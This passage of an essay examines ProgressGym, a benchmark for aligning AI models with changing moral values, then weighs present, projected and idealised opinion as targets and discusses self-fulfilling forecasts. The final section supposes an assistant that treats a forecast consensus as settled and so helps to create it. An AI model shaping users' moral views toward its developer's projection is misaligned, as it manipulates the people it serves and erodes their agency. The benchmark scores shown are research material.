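| Pile of Law (legal and government documents) | 1710–2022 | 1,752,484 | 68.6% |
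| Internet Archive (Library of Congress uploads) | 1770–2010 | 13,319 | 10.8% |

The collection's texts from before 1473 all come from Project Gutenberg, and the medieval ones are partly modern. The published sample for 1269 is an English version of *The Lady Poverty*, an allegory about St Francis, with a transcriber's note still attached. The researchers also used a present-day language model, Mistral-7B, to clean the text and put old or foreign wording into modern English. From 1710, the collection includes many legal documents, so a change in the kind of text could look like a change in values. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the shifting mix of sources may bias their results.

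To represent the people of each century, ProgressGym took Llama 3, which Meta had already trained on modern text, and trained it further on documents from that century. It did this for nine centuries with both the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions, producing 18 historical models. It then used about 3,000 example conversations to teach each model to answer questions. GPT-4 had picked conversations that seemed to express no values and to fit any period.

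The researchers compared the models' values using 5,104 questions, grouped into 19 dimensions. Five are the moral foundations of harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, from the theory that Strimling and colleagues also used. Four are worldviews, from traditional to "integrated". The other ten are moral rules, such as not deceiving people. One question describes a student who has missed a graded assignment and can accept having missed it or invent a family tragedy. A model's score on a dimension depends on how likely it is to choose the answers that favour that value.

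The cosine similarity of two models' 19 scores measures how alike the models are. It is 1 when the scores are in the same proportions, but it is high even for quite different models. If one model scores 0.6 and 0.4 on two dimensions and another scores 0.4 and 0.6, their similarity is (0.24 + 0.24) ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.92.

The historical models seem to reflect the values of their periods only weakly. Models from distant centuries mostly differed more in worldview than models from neighbouring ones, as expected, but all nine were much alike on the moral foundations. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable, but it is at least as likely that Llama 3's modern values survived the extra training. When the larger 13th-century model was asked how God and the King are related, it replied that "in many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by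 God", which describes monarchy from the outside, as a modern encyclopedia does. The researchers accept that the models may not capture the full range of past values, and later trained a second set in the hope of doing better.

### Three tasks

In each task, an AI model goes through the centuries in order. For each century, the historical model answers moral questions by choosing between two responses, and the AI model learns from those choices.

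In PG-Follow, the AI model should match the values of the current century. The model's score is its similarity to that century's historical model, summed over the rounds, with a maximum of 8.

In PG-Predict, an AI model scores higher for matching later values, up to a maximum of 45. For each century, the scorer takes the AI model's highest similarity to that century or any later one, then adds up the results. With three centuries, an AI model whose similarities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, from earliest to latest, earns 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.2 for the round. If the similarities are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, it earns 0.9 three times, or 2.7.

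This rule rewards a model for being close to later values, whether or not those values are good. Qiu and colleagues call it a measure of progress, but whether later values are a proper target is a separate question. The rule also doesn't fully test forecasting, because a model that held 21st-century values from the first round onwards would get full marks without forecasting anything.

PG-Coevolve lets the AI model influence the simulated people. Each round, the researchers train the simulated people first on the next century's answers, to represent the ordinary course of history, and then on the AI model's answers. They score the simulated people by the same rule that PG-Predict applies to the AI model. Simulated people who moved towards later values faster would score higher.

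### Extrapolation by differences

The simplest method is to always train the AI model on the current century's choices. Qiu and colleagues call this lifelong alignment, and in forecasting terms it is the "no change" baseline. Their extrapolating methods instead predict the choices one or two centuries later and train the model on those predictions.

The prediction comes from the differences between successive values. Suppose that support for an answer was 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in three successive centuries:

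- A constant rule repeats the last value and predicts 0.5.
- A linear rule repeats the last step, which was 0.2, and predicts 0.7.
- A quadratic rule assumes that the steps keep growing as they did before. They were 0.1 and 0.2, so the next is 0.3 and the prediction is 0.8.

For the century after that, the quadratic rule predicts 1.2, or 120% support. It has the same defect as the linear trend that predicted more than 100% support for same-sex marriage.

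The paper numbers these rules inconsistently. The main formula sets the M-th difference to zero. With M = 1, the next value equals the last one, so "first-order extrapolation" would be the constant rule. A theorem in the appendix instead fits a polynomial of order M to the last M + 1 centuries, which makes order 1 linear and order 2 quadratic. The appendix's numbering is probably the intended one, because the discussion of the results treats order 1 as different from following.

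The researchers apply the rules to labels rather than shares. For each pair of responses, the label is +1 if the century's model chose the first response and −1 if it chose the second. The linear rule for one century ahead is 2 × the latest label minus the one before. The quadratic rule for two centuries ahead is 6 × the latest, minus 8 × the one before, plus 3 × the one before that. The result determines how many copies of the pair the researchers include in the training data, up to five, so a result of 3 gives three copies.

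| Labels, oldest to latest | Following | Linear, one century ahead | Quadratic, two centuries ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1, −1, +1 | +1 | +3 | +11 |
| +1, −1, +1 | +1 | +3 | +17 |
| −1, +1, +1 | +1 | +1 | −5 |

The last row is a serious problem for the quadratic rule. When a preference has changed once and then held for two centuries, the rule predicts strong support for the opposite preference. If the researchers' code follows the main formula instead of the appendix, "order 2" is linear and the prediction in that row is +1.

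Extrapolation also magnifies errors in the labels. Suppose the true preference never changes but each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. Following would then train on 10% wrong labels, compared with 21% for the linear rule and 41% for the quadratic one, counting copies.

Errors on that scale are realistic for human judgments. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the choices in every session over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to the same choice between 6% and 20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard. Some may have changed their minds on reflection, while others may have been tired or inattentive, and the choices alone are not enough to tell which. A system that extrapolated from such answers would treat both kinds of change as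 the start of a trend.

### Results

The researchers tried each method with two kinds of preference training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and directly trains the language model to make the preferred response in each pair more probable.

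"Iterative" methods start each round from the AI model of the previous round, and "independent" methods start afresh. Higher scores are better, and a dash means that the researchers did not run the combination:

| Method | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO | Coevolve, RLHF | Coevolve, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following, iterative | 3.58 | 7.03 | 23.25 | 31.68 | – | – |
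| Following, independent | 4.28 | 6.91 | 16.84 | 31.34 | 38.65 | 36.65 |
| Linear, iterative | 0.58 | 6.95 | 5.09 | 31.33 | – | – |
| Linear, independent | 6.24 | 6.78 | 27.16 | 31.00 | failed | 36.54 |
| Quadratic, iterative | 2.55 | 6.68 | 18.07 | 30.07 | – | – |
| Quadratic, independent | 6.75 | 6.62 | 29.49 | 29.81 | failed | 38.96 |

On PG-Predict, the forecasting task, extrapolation helped under RLHF, where its best score was 29.49 against 23.25 for following. It did not help under DPO, where the best extrapolating method scored 31.33 and following, which makes no forecast, scored 31.68, the highest on the task.

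The gain under RLHF probably has little to do with foresight. Repeated training sometimes damaged a model so badly that it could no longer answer questions, and the researchers scored such rounds as zero. Under DPO, the average round of PG-Follow scored between 0.83 and 0.88. At that rate, the 3.58 for iterative following under RLHF equals the score from about four rounds out of eight, and the 0.58 for iterative linear extrapolation equals less than one. Qiu and colleagues attribute the quadratic method's lead on PG-Follow to its stability. They also report that the linear method always lost to either following or the quadratic method. This is true of each column, but under DPO the linear method beat the quadratic one on both PG-Follow and PG-Predict.

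The DPO columns are easier to interpret because nothing collapsed. In both tasks, scores fell with each step from following to linear to quadratic extrapolation, as they would if extrapolation mostly magnified noise. The methods also ranked almost identically in the two tasks, and every PG-Predict score was between 4.50 and 4.57 times the matching PG-Follow score, so PG-Predict measured almost nothing that PG-Follow had not. One would expect this if the historical models differ so little that a model close to this century's is also close to those of later centuries.

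The best evidence for extrapolation comes from PG-Coevolve, where the quadratic method led under DPO by 2.3 points. But the same method had the lowest DPO score on PG-Predict, so better forecasts cannot explain its lead. Following under RLHF scored 38.65, almost as high as the quadratic method under DPO. The researchers did not report how the simulated people would have scored without an AI model, so it is unclear whether any method sped up change or only slowed it less than the others did.

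Qiu and colleagues call their algorithms initial attempts but conclude that the problem is tractable. Their results are weak evidence for this. They ran only the smaller models because they lacked computing power, and they report one score for each combination, without a margin of error. A gap of a third of a point, such as the one between following and linear extrapolation under DPO, could easily be due to chance.

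### Steps of a century and new moral ideas

Each step in ProgressGym is a century, which is far too coarse for the trends that pollsters follow. American support for same-sex marriage, for example, rose by more than 40 points and then slipped in less than a third of a century. The nine centuries also form a single history, so even a method that scored well would have been tested only on overlapping stretches of the same record.

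Extrapolating labels can also only strengthen, weaken or reverse answers to questions that someone has already written. To make the questions fit every century, the researchers removed any that mentioned particular events or fairly new things. They concede that new concepts seem to have driven much of the moral change in history, and that their method has no clear way to produce them. In their conference slides, PKU-Alignment's *ProgressGym*, they suggest combining historical data with AI systems that reason about moral philosophy, and they call the gap between explaining past change and predicting future change a key challenge.

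### Work since 2024

The team opened a public leaderboard for other researchers' methods, though its release page, *ProgressGym* (2024), lists some functions as under construction. Later writers mostly cite the project for its aim. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) groups it with other proposals for AI systems that adapt as norms change.

One alternative to forecasting is to update the AI system more often. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled people whose circumstances keep changing, so that the values that serve them best change too. Each person has an AI assistant with its own estimate of their values, and the assistant pulls them towards that estimate. If circumstances drift at a steady speed v, the person's values end up behind them by

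lag = v × (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its estimate, and w is how fast people learn from their circumstances. With the researchers' usual settings (v = 0.002, α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 0.08, twice what it would be without the assistant. Raising λ to 0.5 cuts the lag to 0.048. In their simulations of sudden shocks, people took much longer to recover when the assistant pulled strongly and updated slowly.

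These results come from equations and simulations, with no data on real people, and the model assumes that circumstances determine the best values. Still, frequent updating has a practical advantage over ProgressGym's method. When support for same-sex marriage fell after 2022, an assistant that updated frequently would have followed the decline as readily as the earlier rise, whereas a linear rule fitted to that rise would at first have kept predicting further increases.

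Models trained only on old text, such as TypewriterLM, would make better stand-ins for people of the past, because they do not start with Llama 3's knowledge of the modern world. *Wieszcz-XIX* also lists Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Keeping later material out of the training data remains difficult, and *A Language Model from 1913* reports that a larger historical model, with 13 billion parameters, still showed knowledge from after its cutoff. Models like these cover too short a period for century-long steps, but researchers could compare a 1946-cutoff model's answers to what Americans told pollsters at the time, a check that was not possible for most of ProgressGym's centuries.

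## Whether AI should follow present, projected or idealised opinion

ProgressGym trained an AI model on projected values. Even if the projection had been accurate, that alone would not have been a reason to give a model those values. A developer could instead train a model to follow present opinion or idealised opinion, meaning what people would think if they were better informed and reasoned better. On many questions the choice makes no difference. For example, nearly everyone condemns murder now and presumably will in 2050. The choice matters where opinion is changing, as it was on same-sex marriage in 1996, when Gallup found 27% support.

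The choice between present, projected and idealised opinion matters only when a moral judgment is needed. Requests for advice can need one, and so can preference training, where someone has to decide which of two answers to reward. Questions about what people believe do not. If a user asks what Americans think about same-sex marriage, an assistant should report the latest survey and its date. If a user asks what Americans will think in 2040, it should give a projection with a prediction interval.

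### The case for projected opinion

Present majorities are probably wrong about something, because past ones were. John Danaher notes in *Axiological Futurism* (2021) that most societies long regarded slaves and women as morally inferior to property-owning men. A model trained on opinion in such a society would have kept repeating that view to every user. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, an online essay about advanced AI, argues that most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their current morals.

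A snapshot of public opinion usually goes out of date slowly. Responses to the median General Social Survey question shift by 0.24 points a year, so a three-year-old snapshot is typically less than one point out of date. Even for same-sex marriage, where opinion shifted by 1.76 points a year, the error would be about five points, and newer survey data would correct it without any projection. The case for projection therefore depends on the hope that later generations will abandon moral errors that most people still share.

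A more careful argument appeals to consistency. Suppose you are sure that, once you have learned more and thought harder, you will consider some practice permissible. It would be odd to keep condemning it until then. Usually people are unsure what they will conclude, so the rule uses an average. If a credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, then

credence now = sum of (probability of each later credence × that later credence)

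Someone who sees a 70% chance of ending up with a credence of 0.9 and a 30% chance of ending up with 0.2 should now have a credence of 0.69 (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2). The philosopher Bas van Fraassen called this the reflection principle. The reasoning is that anyone who expects new evidence to raise their credence on average already has grounds to raise it.

The rule fails when something other than evidence and reasoning produces the later credence. For example, a man may expect that at midnight he will be drunk and certain he can drive safely, but that gives him no reason to be certain of it at six that evening.

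Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes blog post *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* applies a similar condition to moral opinion. He wants to make choices that will still look good after his own or society's ethics have "improved" and not merely "changed". Danaher's list of what drives moral change helps to distinguish the two. Changes meet the condition when people notice a contradiction in their values or work out what those values imply, but not when they follow an attractive person's example or fear the consequences of staying as they are.

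Material causes are harder to classify. Danaher thinks it is probably not a coincidence that countries abolished slavery after the industrial revolution had begun, when machines had reduced the need for slave labour. Although machines were no evidence that slavery was wrong, and the arguments against it had been just as good before, machines may have weakened a motive for ignoring those arguments. If so, this economic change improved people's reasoning.

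A series of attitude surveys does not show whether opinion changed for good reasons. Some people who told Pew in 2013 that they had come to favour same-sex marriage said they knew someone gay, and getting to know someone can count as evidence. Others said the shift was inevitable, which is an observation about other people's opinions. Part of the rise in support also came from cohort replacement, as young adults took the place of people who had died without changing their minds. The young adults may have had better reasons for their views, but the turnover itself does not show that.

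### How much a forecast of acceptance is worth

Even certain knowledge that the public will accept a practice can be weak evidence that it is permissible. Suppose a developer starts with a credence of 0.5. If the practice is permissible, there is an 80% chance that the public will come to accept it. If it is not, the chance is still 60%, because fashion, convenience and generational turnover also move opinion. The developer then learns for certain that the public will accept the practice. By Bayes' rule, the new credence is

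(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40 ÷ 0.70 = 0.57

An ordinary forecast is even weaker evidence. The developer's assumptions already implied a 70% chance that the public would accept the practice, so a forecast of 70% would not change the developer's credence. A forecast that raised the chance to 90% would make the credence 0.9 × 0.571 + 0.1 × 0.333, or 0.55, where 0.571 is the credence if the public accepts the practice and 0.333 is the credence if it never does.

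Other assumptions about the public's reliability give very different results:

| Chance of acceptance if permissible | Chance of acceptance if not | Credence if the public accepts it | Credence if the public does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 |

No survey can supply the figures in the second column. To estimate them, a researcher would need a list of impermissible practices and a count of how many the public came to accept, but people disagree about what belongs on the list. Someone who believes in moral progress will choose a low figure, and someone who thinks moral opinion merely drifts will choose 80%. The result of the calculation therefore depends largely on how confident each of them already was in moral progress.

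The share of people who hold a view also differs from the credence anyone should have in it. A projection of 78% support for same-sex marriage does not mean that same-sex marriage is 78% likely to be permissible.

### Popper's objections

In his discussion of Marx in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper rejected what he called moral futurism, the view that what will prevail is right. He regarded it as a version of the doctrine that might is right, with future might in place of present might. Even a correct prediction of the coming order could not settle whether someone should support or resist it.

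According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper began *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in New Zealand in response to fascism and called it part of his "war effort". An observer in 1940 who extended the political trend of the previous decade could have expected fascism to dominate Europe, but that forecast would have been no reason to adopt fascist morality.

In the consistency argument, later acceptance is evidence that a view is right but does not make it right, so the argument can withstand this objection. The objection is a bigger problem for ProgressGym's scoring rule, which rewards closeness to later values whether or not those values are right.

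Popper's other objection, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), is that the course of history depends partly on future discoveries, which nobody can predict because fully predicting a discovery would mean already having made it. Nobody can therefore predict the parts of history that depend on new knowledge. The argument still allows some social forecasts, such as a demographer's estimate of how many of today's adults will be alive in 2050.

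Projected opinion is difficult to treat as moral evidence. Cohort replacement is among the most predictable parts of a change in opinion, but it gives the least reason to think the new opinion is better. New evidence and new arguments would give the most reason to think so, but they are the hardest part to predict.

Strimling and colleagues theorise that opinion changes because existing arguments gradually persuade people. If they are right, the change could be both predictable and reasonable. But a developer can weigh those arguments directly, and after doing so would gain little from a forecast that other people will also find them persuasive.

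Danaher accepts Popper's case against precise prediction. History happens only once, and people react to predictions about themselves. Danaher therefore proposes to map a range of possible future values instead of forecasting one. He separates the predictive study, of how values are likely to change, from the normative study, of how they should. The values of a society can change in three ways:

- its members widen or narrow the circle of beings whose interests count
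- they add something to the list of what is good or bad, or remove it
- they rank the same values differently

A developer could use such scenarios without training a model on any of them. If a model's advice on farm animals would look bad in most plausible futures, the developer has a reason to re-examine the arguments on that subject. The scenarios do not show which future would be an improvement. Danaher observes that people usually see past expansions of moral concern as progress but disagree about whether extending it to artificial beings would also be progress.

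### The direction of change in court

American judges have had to decide whether a trend in moral opinion should count as a reason for a ruling. The Constitution's Eighth Amendment forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", and the US Supreme Court interprets those words by society's "evolving standards of decency". In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Court ruled six to three that states may not execute people with intellectual disabilities.

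In 1989 the justices had found no national consensus against such executions, because only two states with the death penalty banned them and only 14 others had no death penalty. By 2002 the number with a specific ban had risen to 18, and no state had repealed its ban. That was still fewer than half of the 38 states with the death penalty, but Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that the number mattered less than "the consistency of the direction of change".

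Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, pointed out that fourteen years earlier every state with the death penalty had allowed these executions, so the law could hardly have moved in any other direction. He also thought the bans were too new to show whether states would keep them. The oldest was 14 years old, and five had passed in the previous year.

A rough calculation supports Scalia on the second point. The 18 bans had existed for a combined total of about 120 years without a repeal. If states act independently, that record is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with states repealing 2.5% of the bans each year. At that rate, they would repeal two-fifths of the bans within twenty years.

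Scalia called trends "a perilous basis" for constitutional rulings and quoted an example from Justice Sandra Day O'Connor. Michigan abolished the death penalty in 1846, other states followed over the next century, and executions stopped for several years from 1968. In 1972 a judge could have concluded that society had rejected capital punishment. States then brought it back. O'Connor worried that if the justices had declared a consensus and outlawed the death penalty, legislatures probably could not have restored it, and the error would have been hard to detect.

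This applies to AI models too, though less strongly, because a developer can retrain a model more easily than a country can amend its constitution. A model that presents a projected view to millions of users may also influence the opinions that later surveys measure.

Besides relying on the trend, the majority in *Atkins* considered whether they had reason to disagree with it, and concluded that lower culpability weakens the case for retribution while impulsiveness weakens the case for deterrence. The consistency argument requires reasons of this kind. But if they are enough to justify the ruling, it is unclear how much the trend adds. It may have mattered more to the ruling's legitimacy, since unelected judges could point to the choices of elected legislatures. Scalia thought this was a pretence, and that the justices were imposing their own moral feelings.

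The method is still used and disputed. In *Hamm v. Smith*, a case about an inmate with several IQ scores near the limit, Alabama told the justices that the "evolving standards" approach rests on a "dubious methodology", according to SCOTUSblog. PBS reported that the justices dismissed the appeal in May 2026 without deciding it, so *Atkins* stands.

### Present opinion, consent and accountability

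Living people have a claim on an AI model that future people do not. They use it and bear its effects, and they can complain, switch to a competitor or vote for politicians who promise to regulate it. A religious user who asks for advice about a family wedding could fairly object to an assistant that gave more weight to the expected views of people in 2050 than to the user's own.

Present opinion is also easier to check. Anyone can commission a poll to test a developer's claim that a model reflects what the public thinks, but a claim that it reflects what the public will think in 2050 can't be tested until then. In the meantime, a company could choose the curve, starting year and horizon that produced the answer it already preferred.

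Recent reversals in public opinion add to the case against following projected opinion. A model trained in 2022 on projections of rising support for same-sex marriage would have moved away from its users' views as their support fell.

The main objection to following present opinion is that it can entrench error. A majority cannot consent for everyone, and gay couples in 1996 had not agreed to live by the opinion of the 73% who did not support recognising their marriages. Serving each user's own values would help, since a gay user and a religious user could each get advice that suited them. It works less well when a user's plans affect someone else. If a parent wants help changing a gay teenager's orientation, the teenager also has values but may not be part of the conversation.

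People's present opinions can also include a wish to correct their own moral views. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* argues that most people would prefer to leave room for moral growth. If so, a developer who freezes a model at today's majority view goes against something that majority wants. Regular retraining would let the model follow changes in opinion, but a model that only follows opinion cannot help people notice an error that most of them still share.

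### Idealised opinion

Idealised opinion is meant to correct such errors without forecasting what people will actually think. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of it as the goal for a very powerful AI system. His definition, which *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes in full, starts with "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and adds the conditions that we were more like the people we wish we were and had grown up further together. The system would act on people's extrapolated wishes where they converge and do not conflict.

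Idealised opinion nearly meets the condition of the consistency argument by definition, since the imagined changes come mostly from knowledge and better thinking. It excludes changes caused by fashion or by older people dying. It also allows for the possibility that actual opinion will get worse.

No survey measures idealised opinion, because nobody alive has the knowledge and speed of thought it assumes. The nearest substitute is probably a deliberative poll, a method associated with the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers brief a random sample of the public, let them discuss a subject and question experts, and then ask for their views again. This measures what real people think after a few days of discussion. Their answers depend partly on the briefing, since even one short argument shifted readers' answers in Jansson and Strimling's experiment.

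Deciding what counts as better informed also requires a moral judgment. One developer might expect people to become wiser by studying philosophy, and another by going to church. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract problem about a simulated grid. If the hunter-gatherer learned everything the scientist knows, it is hard to say whether the resulting wishes would still be the hunter-gatherer's or a different person's.

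People's extrapolated wishes also might not converge. Better-informed people might still disagree about abortion, for example, and the method would then give no guidance on it.

Yudkowsky's text contains a small illustration of Popper's point about future knowledge. In May 2004 he joked that the text should remain current until late June, when he planned "to have an unexpected insight", and he later added that the insight had taken two days.

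Karnofsky's "future-proof ethics" is more modest, because it is meant to help people alive now make decisions. He calls himself a "moral quasi-realist": he does not think morality is objective, but he cares what a later version of himself who had learned and reflected more would think of his choices. This avoids part of the problem with later publics, since the later judge is the same person.

Karnofsky's main candidate is a small set of principles instead of case-by-case intuition. Applying them means weighing everyone's benefits and harms on a consistent scale and counting every being that can feel pleasure or suffer. He has reservations about this approach and combines it with more conventional ethics. He argues for it by citing Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who supported equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts before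 his death in 1832.

Bentham's record alone is weak evidence, especially since people remember him partly because his views later became widely accepted. By contrast, the Victorian utilitarian James Fitzjames Stephen wrote a book attacking John Stuart Mill's case for the equality of women. Crediting Bentham with being ahead of his time also assumes that the later views are better. Karnofsky accepts that anyone who sees the growing acceptance of homosexuality as a random change will not find the project useful.

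A developer is harder to hold accountable for following idealised opinion than for following projected opinion. People can check a projection for 2050 when that year arrives, but the public will never reach a state in which everyone knows more, thinks faster and has finished reflecting. A developer could therefore attribute almost any view to idealised people. It can reduce this risk by publishing its reasons, which outsiders can dispute even though they cannot test the conclusion.

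### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

In practice, developers mix these options. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the revision of 29 October 2026, which organises the guidance around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the others as harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

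Care includes following relevant social and professional norms. These are presumably present norms, so care gives present opinion some weight. Faithfulness to intent instead means doing what the particular user wants, within limits that OpenAI sets, so a user in a small minority need not get the majority's answer.

In an account of an earlier version of its Model Spec, OpenAI explained why it was reluctant to train models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society. It said this would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That reasoning probably still applies, since Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the newer version philosophically similar. OpenAI has also said that it wants thoughtful answers to culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". An assistant that argued for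 the expected opinion of 2050 would not meet that aim. But OpenAI cannot avoid moral judgments altogether, because it still decides what counts as harm and where the limits are.

Anthropic's new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is closer to following idealised opinion. In its announcement, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", including where people are uncertain or disagree about morality. A poll cannot measure wisdom, and a wise adviser might disagree with the majority. Fortune (2026) reports that the constitution also has some fixed rules, such as never giving meaningful help with biological weapons. These rules apply regardless of present or future public opinion.

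### One question in 1996, 2022 and 2026

Suppose AI assistants had already existed in 1996, and a user had asked one in each of these survey years whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages.

| Year asked | Present opinion | Projected opinion | Idealised opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 27% in favour: no | 46% in 2006: no; 66% in 2016: yes | Depends on the arguments, with little direct evidence |
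| 2022 | 71% in favour: yes | 84% in 2032: yes | Depends on the arguments, with two decades of evidence |
| 2026 | 65% in favour: yes | 50% to 78% in 2036: unclear | Same as 2022 unless people have learned something new |

The projections for 1996 extend the line from the General Social Survey's 11.6% in 1988 to Gallup's 27%. On that line, support is still below half after ten years but above half after twenty, so the answer depends on how far ahead the assistant is supposed to look. The twenty-year figure is fairly close to the 59.2% that the General Social Survey found in 2016, but it is based on only two readings, from different surveys with different questions.

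An assistant that followed the twenty-year projection in 1996 would have reached the answer most Americans now consider right. But if a user had asked why it was right, the assistant could have offered little more than a prediction that most people would agree by 2016. The user could reasonably have replied that most people might still be wrong.

In 2022, present and projected opinion both show majority support, and the logit trend projects an even larger majority. By 2026 the projections differ. If the decline since 2022 continues at 1.5 points a year, support will be 50% in 2036. The slope since 2017 gives 69%, and the slope since 1996 gives 78%. The assistant's developers would have to choose which trend to use, and that choice would determine whether projected opinion is a firm yes or an even split.

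Idealised opinion would change for different reasons. Some objections to same-sex marriage in 1996 were predictions, for example that it would harm children or weaken marriage generally. No country legalised it until the Netherlands did in 2001, but by 2022 researchers had evidence to test these predictions. Objections based on religious authority do not depend on such evidence, and better-informed people might still disagree about them.

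The fall in support for same-sex marriage after 2022 matters to idealised opinion only if people learned something. It could be evidence that recognising these marriages was a mistake if experience of them changed people's minds, but not if Republicans followed their leaders or hostility to transgender people spread to gay couples. The polls do not show which happened, so an assistant would have to look at the reasons people give and judge whether they are good.

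An assistant following OpenAI's guidance against promoting an agenda could give much the same reply in all three years, with the main arguments on each side and the latest poll. The choice between present, projected and idealised opinion would then come up earlier, in preference training, when a rater decides whether a summary that gives both sides equal space is fair or misleading. A rater in 1996 might well have judged that differently from one in 2022.

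## Forecasts of a consensus that AI helps to form

An AI assistant that follows projected opinion may help to bring that opinion about. Suppose a developer forecasts that 60% of the public will accept a practice by 2040, and trains its assistant to treat the practice as acceptable. Millions of people ask the assistant for advice over the following years, and in 2040 a survey finds 60% acceptance. The forecast looks accurate, but acceptance might have reached only 52% if the assistant had taken no side, and the survey cannot show whether the assistant made that difference.

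A self-affecting forecast is one whose publication or use changes the thing being forecast. Economists and philosophers worried about such forecasts long before chatbots existed, usually with market prices or election polls in mind.

### The Oedipus effect and the theorem of 1954

Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the king in Greek myth who fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it. The effect was awkward for Popper, who thought the natural and social sciences share one method. *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that he never resolved the inconsistencies it created in his work.

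A prediction can also make itself wrong. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it up. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives this example and traces the general problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any widely read economic forecast would change what people did and so turn out wrong.

Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a separate paper the same year, concluded that a published forecast can still come true even though people react to it, provided that their response is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices. Simon wrote about elections, in which some voters join the side leading in the polls and others rally to the side behind.

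Let F be the published forecast of support and R(F) the support that results from publishing it. If F is 0%, the result cannot be lower than the forecast. If F is 100%, the result cannot be higher. Somewhere between the two, a continuous R(F) must equal F, and a forecast at that value comes true. For example, suppose

R(F) = 52 + 0.3 × (F − 50)

so that each extra point in the forecast adds 0.3 points to support. A pollster who publishes 50% then finds 52%, and one who publishes 52% finds 52.6%. Setting R(F) equal to F gives 0.7 × F = 37, so F = 52.9%, the only forecast that fulfils itself.

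The response need not be a straight line. People might react strongly to forecasts near 50%, which change the side that seems to be winning, and weakly to forecasts of a lopsided result. An S-shaped response of this kind is

R(F) = 25 + 50 ÷ (1 + 3^((50 − F) ÷ 10))

| Published forecast | Resulting support | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 40% | 37.5% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 62.5% | 2.5 |
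| 70% | 70% | 0 |

Forecasts of 30%, 50% and 70% all come true exactly, so the forecaster can't use accuracy to choose which one to publish. But the choice determines whether most people end up accepting the practice.

The forecast of 50% is also unstable. If a forecaster publishes 52%, support turns out to be 52.7%, and if the forecaster keeps publishing the latest result as the next forecast, support climbs towards 70%. Starting from 48%, the same procedure lowers support towards 30%.

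### Objections to the theorem

The theorem shows that a self-fulfilling forecast exists, but not that anyone can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) objects in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster would have to know people's whole response to the forecast, including how far they will believe it.

Critics have also attacked the assumption of continuity. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports Henshel's 1995 objection that continuous responses are socially unrealistic and that the theorem therefore rarely applies. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that jumps are common when people act only once a prediction crosses a threshold. Suppose opponents of a practice campaign only when a forecast puts acceptance at 50% or more, and acceptance ends at 47% if they campaign and 53% if they don't. Any published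 forecast will then be wrong by at least three points.

Perdomo (2025) partly answers both objections in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. A forecaster who randomises can be right on average even if the response jumps. In the campaign example, the forecaster could choose between 49.9% and 50% by tossing a coin. Acceptance would average 50%, almost the same as the average forecast, although each forecast would miss by about three points. Perdomo's method also learns from observed outcomes, so the forecaster does not have to know the response beforehand.

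However, it needs many outcomes, because its error shrinks only with the square root of their number. A yearly survey takes twenty years to produce twenty outcomes, and the public's response to forecasts could change in that time.

Even a correct average may not be possible in more complicated settings. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

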